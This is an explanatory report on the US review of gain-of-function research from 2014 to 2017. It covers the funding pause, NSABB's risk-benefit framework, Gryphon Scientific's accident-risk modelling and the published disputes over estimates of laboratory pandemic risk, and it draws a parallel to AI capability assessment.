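# Formal Risk–Benefit Assessment of Gain-of-Function Research as a Precedent for AI

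## The US review of gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Biologists do such experiments routinely, mostly on harmless organisms, because changing a function is a good way to learn what a gene does. In public debate, the phrase has come to mean only experiments that could make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more transmissible or more harmful. On 17 October 2014, the United States government halted new federal funding for some of these experiments. It then commissioned a formal analysis of the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 it replaced the halt with review of individual projects. Companies and governments that assess AI models face a similar question, since a model that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone build a biological weapon.

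The term "gain of function" was so broad that it caused officials trouble from the start. In a list of questions and answers for scientists, the U.S. Government (2014) defined it as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity," which includes a great deal of harmless work. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) wrote in a draft, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), that the vast majority of such studies raise no significant safety or security concern. The dispute was over the small remainder, which officials and scientists spent much of the review trying to define.

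### The influenza papers and the first funding rules

The dispute began in late 2011 over the publication of two studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. Teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had produced H5N1 avian influenza viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 does not spread easily from person to person, and most people who catch it have had contact with animals. But it was killing about 60 percent of the people it infected, by the estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters of the experiments wanted to know whether such a virus could arise in nature and how to prepare for it. Critics feared that a virus would escape from the laboratory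 and that the papers would show others how to repeat the work.

NSABB was established in 2004, has up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, and can only give advice. On 20 December 2011, the government acted on that advice and asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the two papers' main conclusions but withhold details that could help others replicate the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and influenza researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's press notice, *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The halt lasted about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

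At the end of March 2012, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, called the board to a closed two-day meeting on revised versions of the papers. The board had run into legal and logistical barriers to publishing the papers with parts removed, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), and it changed its advice, recommending that the journals publish the revised papers in full. Both papers came out that June.

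By then the experiments were over, and all that remained to decide was how much to publish. Officials turned to reviewing proposals before funding them. In February 2013 HHS adopted rules for proposals that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals, and it later extended them to H7N9, another avian influenza virus. Under these rules, which NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) summarizes, HHS considered a proposal's scientific and public health merits and its biosafety, biosecurity and dual use risks, and set the precautions researchers had to take.

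Biosafety is protection against accidents with pathogens, such as a laboratory worker catching an infection and carrying it home. Biosecurity is protection against theft or deliberate misuse, whether by intruders or staff. Research is dual use when it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also help someone do harm; NSABB (2012) described such research as having "the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications." Almost any useful biology fits that definition, so US policy concentrates on "dual use research of concern," a smaller class whose products or knowledge someone could directly misapply. Accident records and engineering data help in assessing biosafety, but biosecurity depends on what hostile people want and are able to do, which is mainly a matter for police and intelligence services.

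### The funding pause

In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents came to light at federal laboratories. Some involved the handling of anthrax and avian influenza, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*. In a talk included in National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), biosafety specialist Barbara Johnson described shipments of supposedly harmless pathogens that were not harmless, and the discovery of viable smallpox virus in an NIH storage area. No one was infected in the recent American cases. On 18 August, the White House told federal agencies that work with pathogens to search their facilities and account for what they held.

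The accidents were relevant to gain-of-function research even though, as NSABB acknowledged, none of them involved it. The risk of an experiment with a pathogen depends on how likely the pathogen is to escape and how much damage it would do outside the laboratory, and the accidents were evidence about the likelihood of escape. That government laboratories could lose track of smallpox was a reason to reexamine confidence in containment, especially for viruses that might start a pandemic. The U.S. Government explained the decision similarly, saying that the incidents had led it to reassess the risks and benefits of funding a subset of experiments.

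The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. It would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to give certain viruses enhanced pathogenicity (the ability to cause disease) in mammals, or enhanced transmissibility among mammals by the respiratory route. The pause covered any strain of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Officials chose these viruses because they can cause serious illness and, in the government's judgment, could cause a pandemic. The test was the result a scientist could reasonably expect, regardless of the experiment's purpose, so the pause could apply to vaccine research as well as to research driven by curiosity.

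Scientists could still characterize and test naturally occurring viruses, unless they had reason to expect that the tests would make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. Work on isolated genes, computer modeling and ordinary influenza surveillance also continued. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

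NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to 14 institutions about them. Work under federal contracts stopped, but the government could only ask researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, because the pause applied to new funding. NIH later exempted several projects, including attempts to develop an animal model for MERS. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the number of paused projects as 21. The pause probably affected more research than these counts show. Ryan Ritterson, an analyst who worked for the contractor on the risk assessment, told NSABB in May 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them.

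The pause applied only to federal funding. Companies and foundations could continue experiments they paid for themselves, though the government encouraged everyone to join the pause. This gap was not trivial. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States is done in the private sector.

Officials expected to finish the review within a year, allowing six months for the advisory work and three for writing a policy, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

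### Who did what

On 22 October 2014 the government charged NSABB with advising on the design and conduct of a risk and benefit assessment, and then recommending a general approach to evaluating proposed gain-of-function studies. The government assigned the assessment itself to an outside contractor and public debate to the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science.

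The October plan provided for a single National Academies conference, to discuss the board's draft recommendations. By November officials had added an earlier one, where scientists and critics could comment on the design of the assessment before it began. It was held under Harvey Fineberg on 15 and 16 December 2014, with 140 people attending in person and about 300 watching online. According to the National Academies, Fineberg told them that the meeting was meant to set out the questions and identify which disagreements would matter most to a decision, not to reach consensus. The later symposium, on 10 and 11 March 2016, dealt with the draft recommendations, according to the National Academies' *Gain-of-function research summary of the second symposium, March 10-11, 2016*.

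Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Takoma Park, Maryland, won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Rocco Casagrande led the work and presented the plan to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015). Gryphon supplied 14 staff, and two subcontractors supplied another eight. They divided the work into accidents and natural disasters, biosecurity, and benefits. They would count risks that arose within five years, and benefits from research done within five years even if the benefits themselves came later.

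The plan also explained how to study experiments that nobody had yet performed, in laboratories that did not yet do such work. The analysts would describe a pathogen by a few characteristics, such as how easily it spreads, and a laboratory by its containment features, then vary each characteristic to see how much the risk changed. This would let the board ask how the risk would change if more sites did the work or if they used different containment. The 1,001-page report was dated 8 December 2015. Casagrande presented it to the board a month later, describing an eight-month study meant to find the change in risk when researchers work with modified viruses instead of unmodified ones.

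NIH ran the review through its Office of Science Policy, which administers NSABB and oversaw the contractors. NIH had also funded the H5N1 experiments and most likely had more at stake in the outcome than any other agency. The government partly addressed this problem by using an outside firm for the analysis and holding the board's meetings in public, but the firm still answered to NIH. NIH separately commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, which became Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*.

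NSABB met on 24 May 2016 to settle its recommendations. The main one was to require an extra review before funding a narrow class of proposals. On 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance for agencies that wanted to fund such work. HHS explained that an agency would satisfy the conditions for lifting the pause by adopting a suitable review process. HHS issued its own process on 19 December 2017, the framework known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), which also replaced the 2013 influenza rules. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day.

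### What a formal assessment meant

People had been arguing about the risks of these experiments since 2011. In a formal assessment, by contrast, analysts break the path to harm into steps, estimate each step from stated evidence, and show their assumptions so that others can check them. At the December 2014 symposium, Charles Haas of Drexel University described the standard procedure, which dates back to a 1983 National Research Council report. Analysts first ask whether an agent causes a given harm, how many people would be exposed to it and to how much, and how the chance of illness rises with the dose. They then combine the answers into an overall statement of risk, with its uncertainty. According to the National Academies' summary, Haas complained that the debate had paid little attention to exposure and dose and had jumped straight to the overall statement.

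Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University warned the same audience that the numbers would reflect value judgments. An analyst who counts deaths treats a death at 80 the same as a death at 8, while one who counts years of life lost gives the death at 8 more weight. Switching measures can therefore reverse the ranking of two hazards even when the facts about them are unchanged. Fischhoff also cited a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power plants, an early attempt to calculate the probability of a very rare disaster. Its reviewers praised the effort. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty.

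NSABB wrote its instructions for the contractor with these problems in mind. A working group of 13 members drafted them between December 2014 and April 2015, and the full board approved the framework unanimously on 5 May 2015. Gryphon already had its contract, and Casagrande presented the firm's plan at the same meeting. The framework has twelve principles. Several, such as clarity and the use of real data, would apply to any competent study, while others are specific to this assessment.

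The NSABB wanted the risks and benefits of *not* doing the research examined as thoroughly as those of doing it. Natural influenza kills up to 500,000 people a year, according to a figure the board later quoted from Gryphon's report, so forgoing an experiment that would lead to a better vaccine would mean more deaths. An analysis limited to what might go wrong in the laboratory would leave out those deaths. Deciding not to proceed also has a benefit, since it removes whatever accident risk the experiment carried.

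The board also told the contractor to compare gain-of-function experiments with alternative methods that might yield the same or similar knowledge. If a safer experiment would answer the same question, the answer gives little reason to run the dangerous one. The most important benefit is therefore the *unique benefit*, the part that no available alternative would supply. The board also wanted the alternatives' own risks and limits analyzed impartially.

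The framework is strict about uncertainty. It required the analysts to document the sources and quality of their data, state their assumptions, give ranges to show how confident they were, and test sensitivity, meaning how much a result changes when one input changes. They had to address a question even when the data were poor. This requirement matters because the worst outcome, a pandemic from a modified virus, had no recorded case. The board still wanted the analysis to include such unlikely but disastrous events, up to the worst that the analysts could reasonably foresee.

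Benefits had to meet the same standard as risks. For both, the board asked what might happen, how probable it was and how much harm or good it would do. For benefits, it also asked how soon they could realistically arrive. This was a demanding request, because scientists who apply for grants seldom have to estimate how probable their promised benefits are. The board conceded that benefits in the distant future would be hard to analyze.

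Last, the board asked the analysts to try to express risks and benefits in the same terms, recognizing that this might not always be feasible. A reader can subtract expected deaths from expected lives saved, but weighing expected deaths against a written account of scientific promise requires a judgment that the analysis cannot supply. Gryphon's plan of the same day already described the benefit assessment as qualitative, on the ground that the benefits had not yet been realized.

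The framework also fixed what the contractor had to look for. It has seven categories of risk:

- Biosafety: laboratory accidents, and the infections and outbreaks that might follow, with risks to workers and to the public assessed separately.
- Physical and personnel security: theft, break-ins, terrorism and deliberate release, including by insiders. The framework uses "biosecurity" for this category.
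- Proliferation: the chance that one set of experiments leads to many more, some of them in places with weaker safety standards.
- Information risk: harm that published results, as opposed to the pathogen itself, might help someone to cause.
- Agricultural risk: outbreaks among pigs, poultry and other farm animals.
- Economic risk: lost productivity, agricultural damage and liability after a release.
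- Loss of public confidence: damage to trust in science after an accident or an act of misuse.

There are five categories of benefit:

- Scientific knowledge, especially knowledge that other methods cannot provide.
- Biosurveillance: better detection and monitoring of disease in people, farm animals and wildlife.
- Medical countermeasures: vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.
- Informing policy decisions, such as which vaccines or drugs to stockpile.
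- Economic benefits, such as lower health care costs.

The categories overlap. A theft, for instance, is a security failure that could also cause economic damage and a loss of trust. NSABB observed that some of the benefits depend on other conditions. Knowing what a dangerous influenza virus looks like helps surveillance only where somebody is sampling birds and reading the results, and Gryphon's plan listed limited surveillance among the barriers that could keep a finding from being useful. Some categories are also harder to measure than others. Epidemiologists can model infections after an accident, but nobody has a comparable model for public confidence in science or the value of basic knowledge.

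### AI capability assessment

An AI capability assessment is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of what people can do with its help. For biological hazards, assessors may test the model directly with questions and tasks. They may also compare the work of a group that has access to the model with that of a similar group that doesn't; the improvement is called *uplift*. Assessors look to the gain-of-function review because NSABB and Gryphon also dealt with knowledge that is useful to both vaccine makers and weapon makers, and with a feared disaster whose odds couldn't be calculated from past cases. The review may also help them see what capability tests leave out. High uplift on a dangerous task is evidence about hazard, but it doesn't show how much good the model would do or whether a safer tool would do as well. NSABB told its contractor to examine both the benefits of gain-of-function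 research and the alternatives to it. The Congressional Research Service lists the use of AI with biological design tools among the safer routes to better vaccines and drugs that critics of gain-of-function research propose.

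## Accident risk: relative and absolute estimates

The study of accidents was the only fully quantitative part of the Gryphon assessment. Casagrande explained the method to the board in January 2016, in slides included in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016). The analysts treated accident risk as the product of three factors:

> risk = probability of an infection outside containment × probability that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak

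Analysts who have a number for every factor can use this formula to calculate an *absolute risk*, such as expected deaths per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year). They can also compare two activities to calculate a *relative risk*, such as how many times riskier it is to work with a modified virus than with the unmodified one. The government had asked Gryphon for an absolute figure. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that Gryphon reported relative risks instead because it lacked the data for a reliable absolute estimate.

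### From accident to pandemic

Gryphon used fault trees to estimate the first factor. An analyst starts a fault tree with an unwanted event, such as a worker going home infected, and works backward through the failures that could lead to it. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

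Suppose contaminated air escapes only if an exhaust fan fails and a worker also mishandles the alarm. If the fan fails on one day in 1,000 and workers mishandle 3 percent of alarms, contaminated air escapes on about 3 days in 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, but in Gryphon's scenarios, according to Ritterson and Casagrande, a wrong response to the alarm was also about 30 times as likely as a fan failure.

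Few of the inputs had a single known value; one laboratory might infect animals twice a year and another twenty times. Gryphon therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculates the result. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Gryphon calculated that an infection was 0.03 times as likely in a laboratory working with SARS virus as in one working with seasonal influenza under less strict containment, and 90% of the simulated results lay between 0.02 and 0.04. That range reflects only the uncertainty the analysts entered. If they borrowed an error rate from another industry and it did not fit laboratories, the true value could lie well outside it.

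Interviews supplied many of the inputs. Published papers seldom record how often a laboratory runs a certain kind of experiment or how many animals it uses, so Gryphon Scientific asked the researchers who did the work. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) also contains questions for laboratory safety officials, staff of local hospitals and clinics, and local public health officials, because their response to an exposed worker affects whether an infection spreads. Interviews were probably the only way to learn such details, though people have some reason to present their own workplace favorably to a risk analyst.

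For the second factor, Gryphon estimated how often an infection would grow into an outbreak that local authorities could not stop. Chance has a large effect at this stage, because one sick worker may infect nobody while another infects ten people. Gryphon therefore used a branching-process model, which follows each case separately and draws at random the number of people it infects, with an average equal to the reproduction number. Even when the reproduction number is above one, many chains of infection die out by chance, especially if a few people cause most of the spread. Gryphon included public health measures in the model and used the share of simulated outbreaks that kept growing despite them as the probability of escape from local control.

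Once many thousands of people are ill, chance matters less and averages are good enough. For the third factor, Gryphon used epidemic models that divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, and calculate how many people move from one group to the next over time. Deaths depend on the number of infections and the case fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. The results also depended on whether communities could keep up social distancing during a pandemic, which is hard to predict.

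Most simulated accidents caused no outbreak. In December 2015, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, reviewed the draft report's figures in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. According to Klotz (2015), Gryphon estimated that about 2 percent of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would cause a local outbreak and that about 20 percent of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. Multiplying these figures implies that 0.4 percent of laboratory infections, or one in 250, would lead to a pandemic.

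### Why relative risk was easier to estimate

In February 2016, Casagrande showed how a reviewer could apply the model to a proposed experiment. The reviewer describes the starting virus and works out which of its properties the experiment could change. The Gryphon report then shows how much such a change would affect the chance of escape from local control and the number of deaths, and the reviewer multiplies the two increases. One of Casagrande's examples was an experiment that would modify a recently circulating influenza virus. An outbreak of the modified virus would be 2–3 times as likely to escape local control, and a pandemic would kill about 10 times as many people:

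> relative risk = (2 to 3) × 10 = 20 to 30

The chance that a worker catches the virus in the first place does not appear in this calculation. The laboratory, the staff and the procedures are the same for both viruses, so Gryphon treated the chance of infection as the same too. Let *P* be that chance, *E* the probability that an outbreak of the unmodified virus escapes local control, and *D* the deaths it would then cause. Taking 2.5 as the middle of the range:

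> (*P* × 2.5*E* × 10*D*) ÷ (*P* × *E* × *D*) = 25

*P*, *E* and *D* cancel, so the modified virus is 25 times as risky whether workers catch the virus once in 500 laboratory-years or once in 50,000. But the absolute risk is 100 times as high in the first case, and an analyst cannot calculate it without knowing *P*.

The cancellation works only if the two activities share the unknown quantity. Gryphon argued, in a passage Klotz quotes, that workers make the same mistakes equally often whatever pathogen they are handling. This seems reasonable for two viruses in one laboratory, although people may take more care with a virus that frightens them. It is less convincing for laboratories with different protective equipment, because the protection a respirator gives depends on how reliably people wear and maintain it, and Gryphon had no good data on that.

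Some uncertainties do not cancel. The factors of 2–3 and 10 describe the difference between the two viruses, so any error in them directly affects the ratio. Casagrande had warned the board in January that nobody could translate results from animals or cells into specific predictions for human populations. For example, a virus that spreads more easily between ferrets might also spread more easily in a city, but no one could say by how much. Gryphon's ratios therefore describe what would follow if an experiment gave a virus a certain property, but not how likely the experiment is to do so. In the influenza example, Gryphon also did not know whether infections from an accident would add to the usual seasonal infections or partly replace them.

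A reader also can't tell from the ratio whether a risk is large. If work with the unmodified virus causes one expected death in a million laboratory-years, work with the modified virus causes 25 in the same period, a risk most people would ignore. If the unmodified virus causes one expected death in 100 laboratory-years, the modified virus causes one every four laboratory-years. Casagrande thought that a ratio was enough to justify stronger precautions for the modified virus, but that deciding whether to fund the experiment also required an agreed level of acceptable risk.

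### Missing data on human error

Gryphon could not calculate a rigorous absolute risk because it had almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories. It had better data on influenza outbreaks, which epidemiologists have studied for a century, and on equipment failures, which manufacturers and engineers measure. But most of the accidents in Gryphon's model began with a person spilling something, cutting a hand or misusing a machine. Even mechanical failures usually set off a warning that someone had to miss or ignore for an accident to follow. Mistakes after an exposure also mattered, because a worker who reports the exposure at once and follows the isolation rules is much less likely to infect anyone else.

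Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of human error rates taken directly from work of this kind, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. Earlier risk assessments for high-containment laboratories had measured equipment failure in detail but either left out human error or assumed one rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon instead borrowed error rates for similar tasks from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power, which have studied human reliability for decades.

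Borrowed error rates are better than none, but a nuclear plant operator and a virologist handling an animal work under different conditions, and nobody knows how much their error rates differ. Casagrande told the National Academies audience that this gap had prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk, and that the relative approach had "cancelled out" much of the uncertainty. That is a fair description of the strength of Gryphon's method, but it also means the assessment could not dependably answer the public's most obvious question, which is how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic.

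### Two absolute estimates from the same records

Other scientists had published absolute estimates before Gryphon began work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security supported the funding pause. In December 2014, they published an illustrative calculation for experiments that would create a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014).

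They began with accident reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about select agents, the pathogens and toxins under special federal regulation. The reports recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest of four standard containment levels, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. From simple models and a simulation of an infected worker, they estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

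They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article originally printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match its inputs. An erratum later corrected the figures, but Selgelid repeats the original ones. Multiplying by the probability of a pandemic gives an expected toll of roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. This toll is an average, and even at the higher probability, about 999 laboratory-years in 1,000 would pass without a pandemic.

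Lipsitch and Inglesby also used data from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' own BSL3 laboratories, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours. This rate, about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, gave an even higher risk. They listed reasons their figures might be too high, including stricter containment than ordinary BSL3 and the possibility that a virus adapted to animals would spread poorly in people. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

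Fouchier, whose H5N1 experiments had helped start the controversy, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He adjusted the same CDC records for the precautions at Erasmus Medical Center and concluded that an infection followed by further spread would happen there far less often than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered the same day in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

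Per laboratory-year, the two estimates of the probability differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks that factor into Fouchier's assumptions.

| Assumption by Fouchier | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four BSL3 infections involved a virus, so the count is below one | 4 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
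| Risk depends on the number of workers: 10 at Erasmus, against an average of 34 per laboratory in the records | 3.4 | Workers with access spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of workers | 3 | Past accident rates already reflect vaccination |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Past accident rates already reflect prompt treatment |
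| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if staff notice the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and staff must first notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets and spreads less well in people | 2 | This conflicts with the original reason for using ferrets |

The first five assumptions lower the chance of infection about 2,000-fold, to one in a million per laboratory-year. The other three lower the chance of further spread 20,000-fold. Fouchier also rejected the high death toll that Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed but gave no figure of his own, so his paper contains no estimate of expected deaths to compare with theirs.

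Fouchier was right that an average accident rate is a poor guide to an unusually careful laboratory, but several of his numbers are hard to defend. The first rests on the absence of recorded infections with viruses. When an event has not happened in *N* laboratory-years, statisticians usually give the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate as zero to 3/*N*. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is about 0.15 percent, not much below the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. The true limit is higher because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses or did not operate at BSL3. In a 1976 count cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026), viruses caused 1,049 of 3,921 laboratory infections, which gives no reason to think that they are exempt.

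A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as if they were independent. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby report that the one published simulation of such an escape estimated a 5 to 15 percent chance of an infection going unnoticed. If staff miss even 5 percent of infections, treatment and quarantine together cannot reduce the overall risk more than twentyfold, however well they work in the other cases. Fouchier's factors for these two measures multiply to 500. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to a similar weakness in the precautions inside the laboratory. In all three of the recent CDC accidents, staff had moved dangerous material out of BSL3 facilities believing it was harmless or contained only a milder virus, so the safeguards in those facilities could not protect people in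 the laboratories that received it.

Fouchier also argued that laboratory infections have rarely spread to other people. The simulation study *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli, Fumanelli and colleagues, 2013) supports this. Between 2004 and 2010, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases, which included 11 infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. But as Fouchier noted, none of the 11 involved a virus. They are weak evidence about a virus that researchers have altered to spread through the air.

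The dispute over ferrets is partly about consistency. Scientists had justified the experiments by saying that spread between ferrets helps predict spread between people. If it predicts well, the modified viruses are dangerous, but the experiments are less useful for identifying threats if it predicts badly. Lipsitch and Inglesby recalled that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make."

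### Klotz's calculations

Klotz entered this argument in April 2015 and showed how much depends on the chance of further spread. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, provisionally accepted Fouchier's one-in-a-million chance of infection, but assumed that 10 percent of infections would lead to a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people:

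> 0.000001 × 0.1 × 140,000,000 = 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year

If the chance of spread is one in 100,000, roughly Fouchier's estimate, the same calculation gives one expected death in about 700 laboratory-years. Klotz was thinking of infections that reach the community unnoticed, which Fouchier's quarantine would not stop. So the disagreement again depends on how reliably staff detect infections.

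Klotz also objected to describing risk as one accident in so many years. If the yearly chance of an infection is one in a million, the chance of at least one within a million years is 63 percent. For planning, a more useful figure is the chance of an infection in any of the laboratories doing the research, over the whole period of the work. With *n* laboratories working for *y* years and a yearly chance *P* in each, the probability of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*yn*). For 30 laboratories over ten years, Fouchier's rate gives 0.03 percent, while the rate from the CDC records gives 45 percent.

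Fouchier (2015) responded in the same issue with *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He conceded that the tenfold reduction for his laboratory's precautions was an assumption that needed further analysis, and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study. But he thought Klotz had given no reason for the 10 percent chance of spread, and said that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories in 2017. The number of laboratories affects the total risk but not Klotz's figure of 14 deaths per laboratory. The objection about spread matters much more, and neither scientist had measured the chance of spread.

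In December, Klotz examined chapter 6 of Gryphon's draft, on biosafety. Gryphon knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. Since some might have gone unreported, it considered a range of zero to ten infections. It calculated that if there had been three, accidents across all 100 laboratories would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz used the same three hypothetical infections to estimate expected deaths from work on an avian influenza virus modified to spread through the air among mammals. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15 percent per laboratory-year. Klotz assumed that such work would use the same containment as work with SARS virus, and so multiplied this rate by Gryphon's relative figure of 0.03. Multiplying the result by the 0.4 percent chance that an infection leads to a pandemic gives about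 one pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years. If a pandemic infected a quarter of the world and killed 5 percent of those infected, about 90 million people would die, so the expected toll is 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that many expected deaths.

This figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests. It is proportional to the number of infections Gryphon assumed, so the firm's range of zero to ten gives anything from no deaths to about 55. The 0.4 percent was an estimate for seasonal influenza that Klotz applied to a different virus, and the true case fatality rate of the modified virus is unknown. Klotz did show that a risk can seem remote when expressed in years but still be hard to accept once the number of deaths is included.

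Klotz suspected that the real figure was 50 times higher, or 820 deaths. Gryphon had assumed that a pandemic can follow only if an infected worker first causes a local outbreak, which happens in 2 percent of cases. Klotz considered this step unnecessary because one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly. But Casagrande's slides suggest a reason to keep it. Laboratories monitor workers' health and isolate them after exposures, so an infected worker is much less likely to spread the infection than an infected member of the public. Removing the step would mean assuming that these measures never work. Klotz's other criticisms are stronger. The chapter often did not give sources for its data, and it did not use the CDC accident records on which the earlier estimates relied.

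Later writers used Gryphon's absolute estimates despite the firm's warnings. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) puts Gryphon's estimate of the chance that an accident in American research causes a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent per year. The top of this range is close to the top of the range Klotz quotes, but the bottom is about ten times lower. The paper then multiplies the range by eight to cover deliberate misuse and research in other countries, to get 0.016 to 0.8 percent. Any error in the assumed number of infections carries over into that result.

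### What accident records can add

Public records since the review support Gryphon's view that people cause most accidents. *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) attributes 86 of 128 incidents reported to NIH (67 percent) to human error, and notes that reporting had been sporadic. The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of NIH incident reports describing hundreds of accidents, and found that scientists and safety officers varied widely in how seriously they took the accidents. In one case, a ferret infected with a reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus bit a researcher in New York, who went home to quarantine.

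These records show what kinds of mistakes happen, but not how often they happen per hour of work. Analysts also need to know how many laboratories and workers could have had an accident, not just how many did. Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the United States did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. They proposed a national database modeled on the one in American aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew narrowly avoided the same accident. The other airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The government then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, including those that did no harm. Near misses are especially useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters because they happen often enough to count.

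Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the infectious disease institute's budget, would pay for useful research and tracking. NSABB recommended a database of accidents and near misses, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt this. Some institutions were also reluctant to share reports, fearing bad publicity or a reputation for being unsafe.

More recent research has not brought the absolute estimates closer together. The 2026 study of routine screening still introduces the problem with a count of more than 50 accidental exposures between 1975 and 2016, and a count alone does not give a rate. Incident reports from 2025 and 2026 may or may not narrow the difference. A longer list of accidents would do little to settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics, who would need to know how many hours people work with dangerous viruses at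 BSL3 and what share of infections staff detect before the worker goes home.

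## Risk from deliberate misuse and published information

Gryphon could take rates of human error from other industries, but it had no comparable data on attacks. Attacks with laboratory pathogens have been too rare to estimate their frequency, and future attackers may have different aims and abilities from past ones. Selgelid thought accident risk was perhaps more feasible to measure than misuse risk. NSABB's working group was blunter about the likelihood of a malicious act, writing that there was "no way to make such an estimate."

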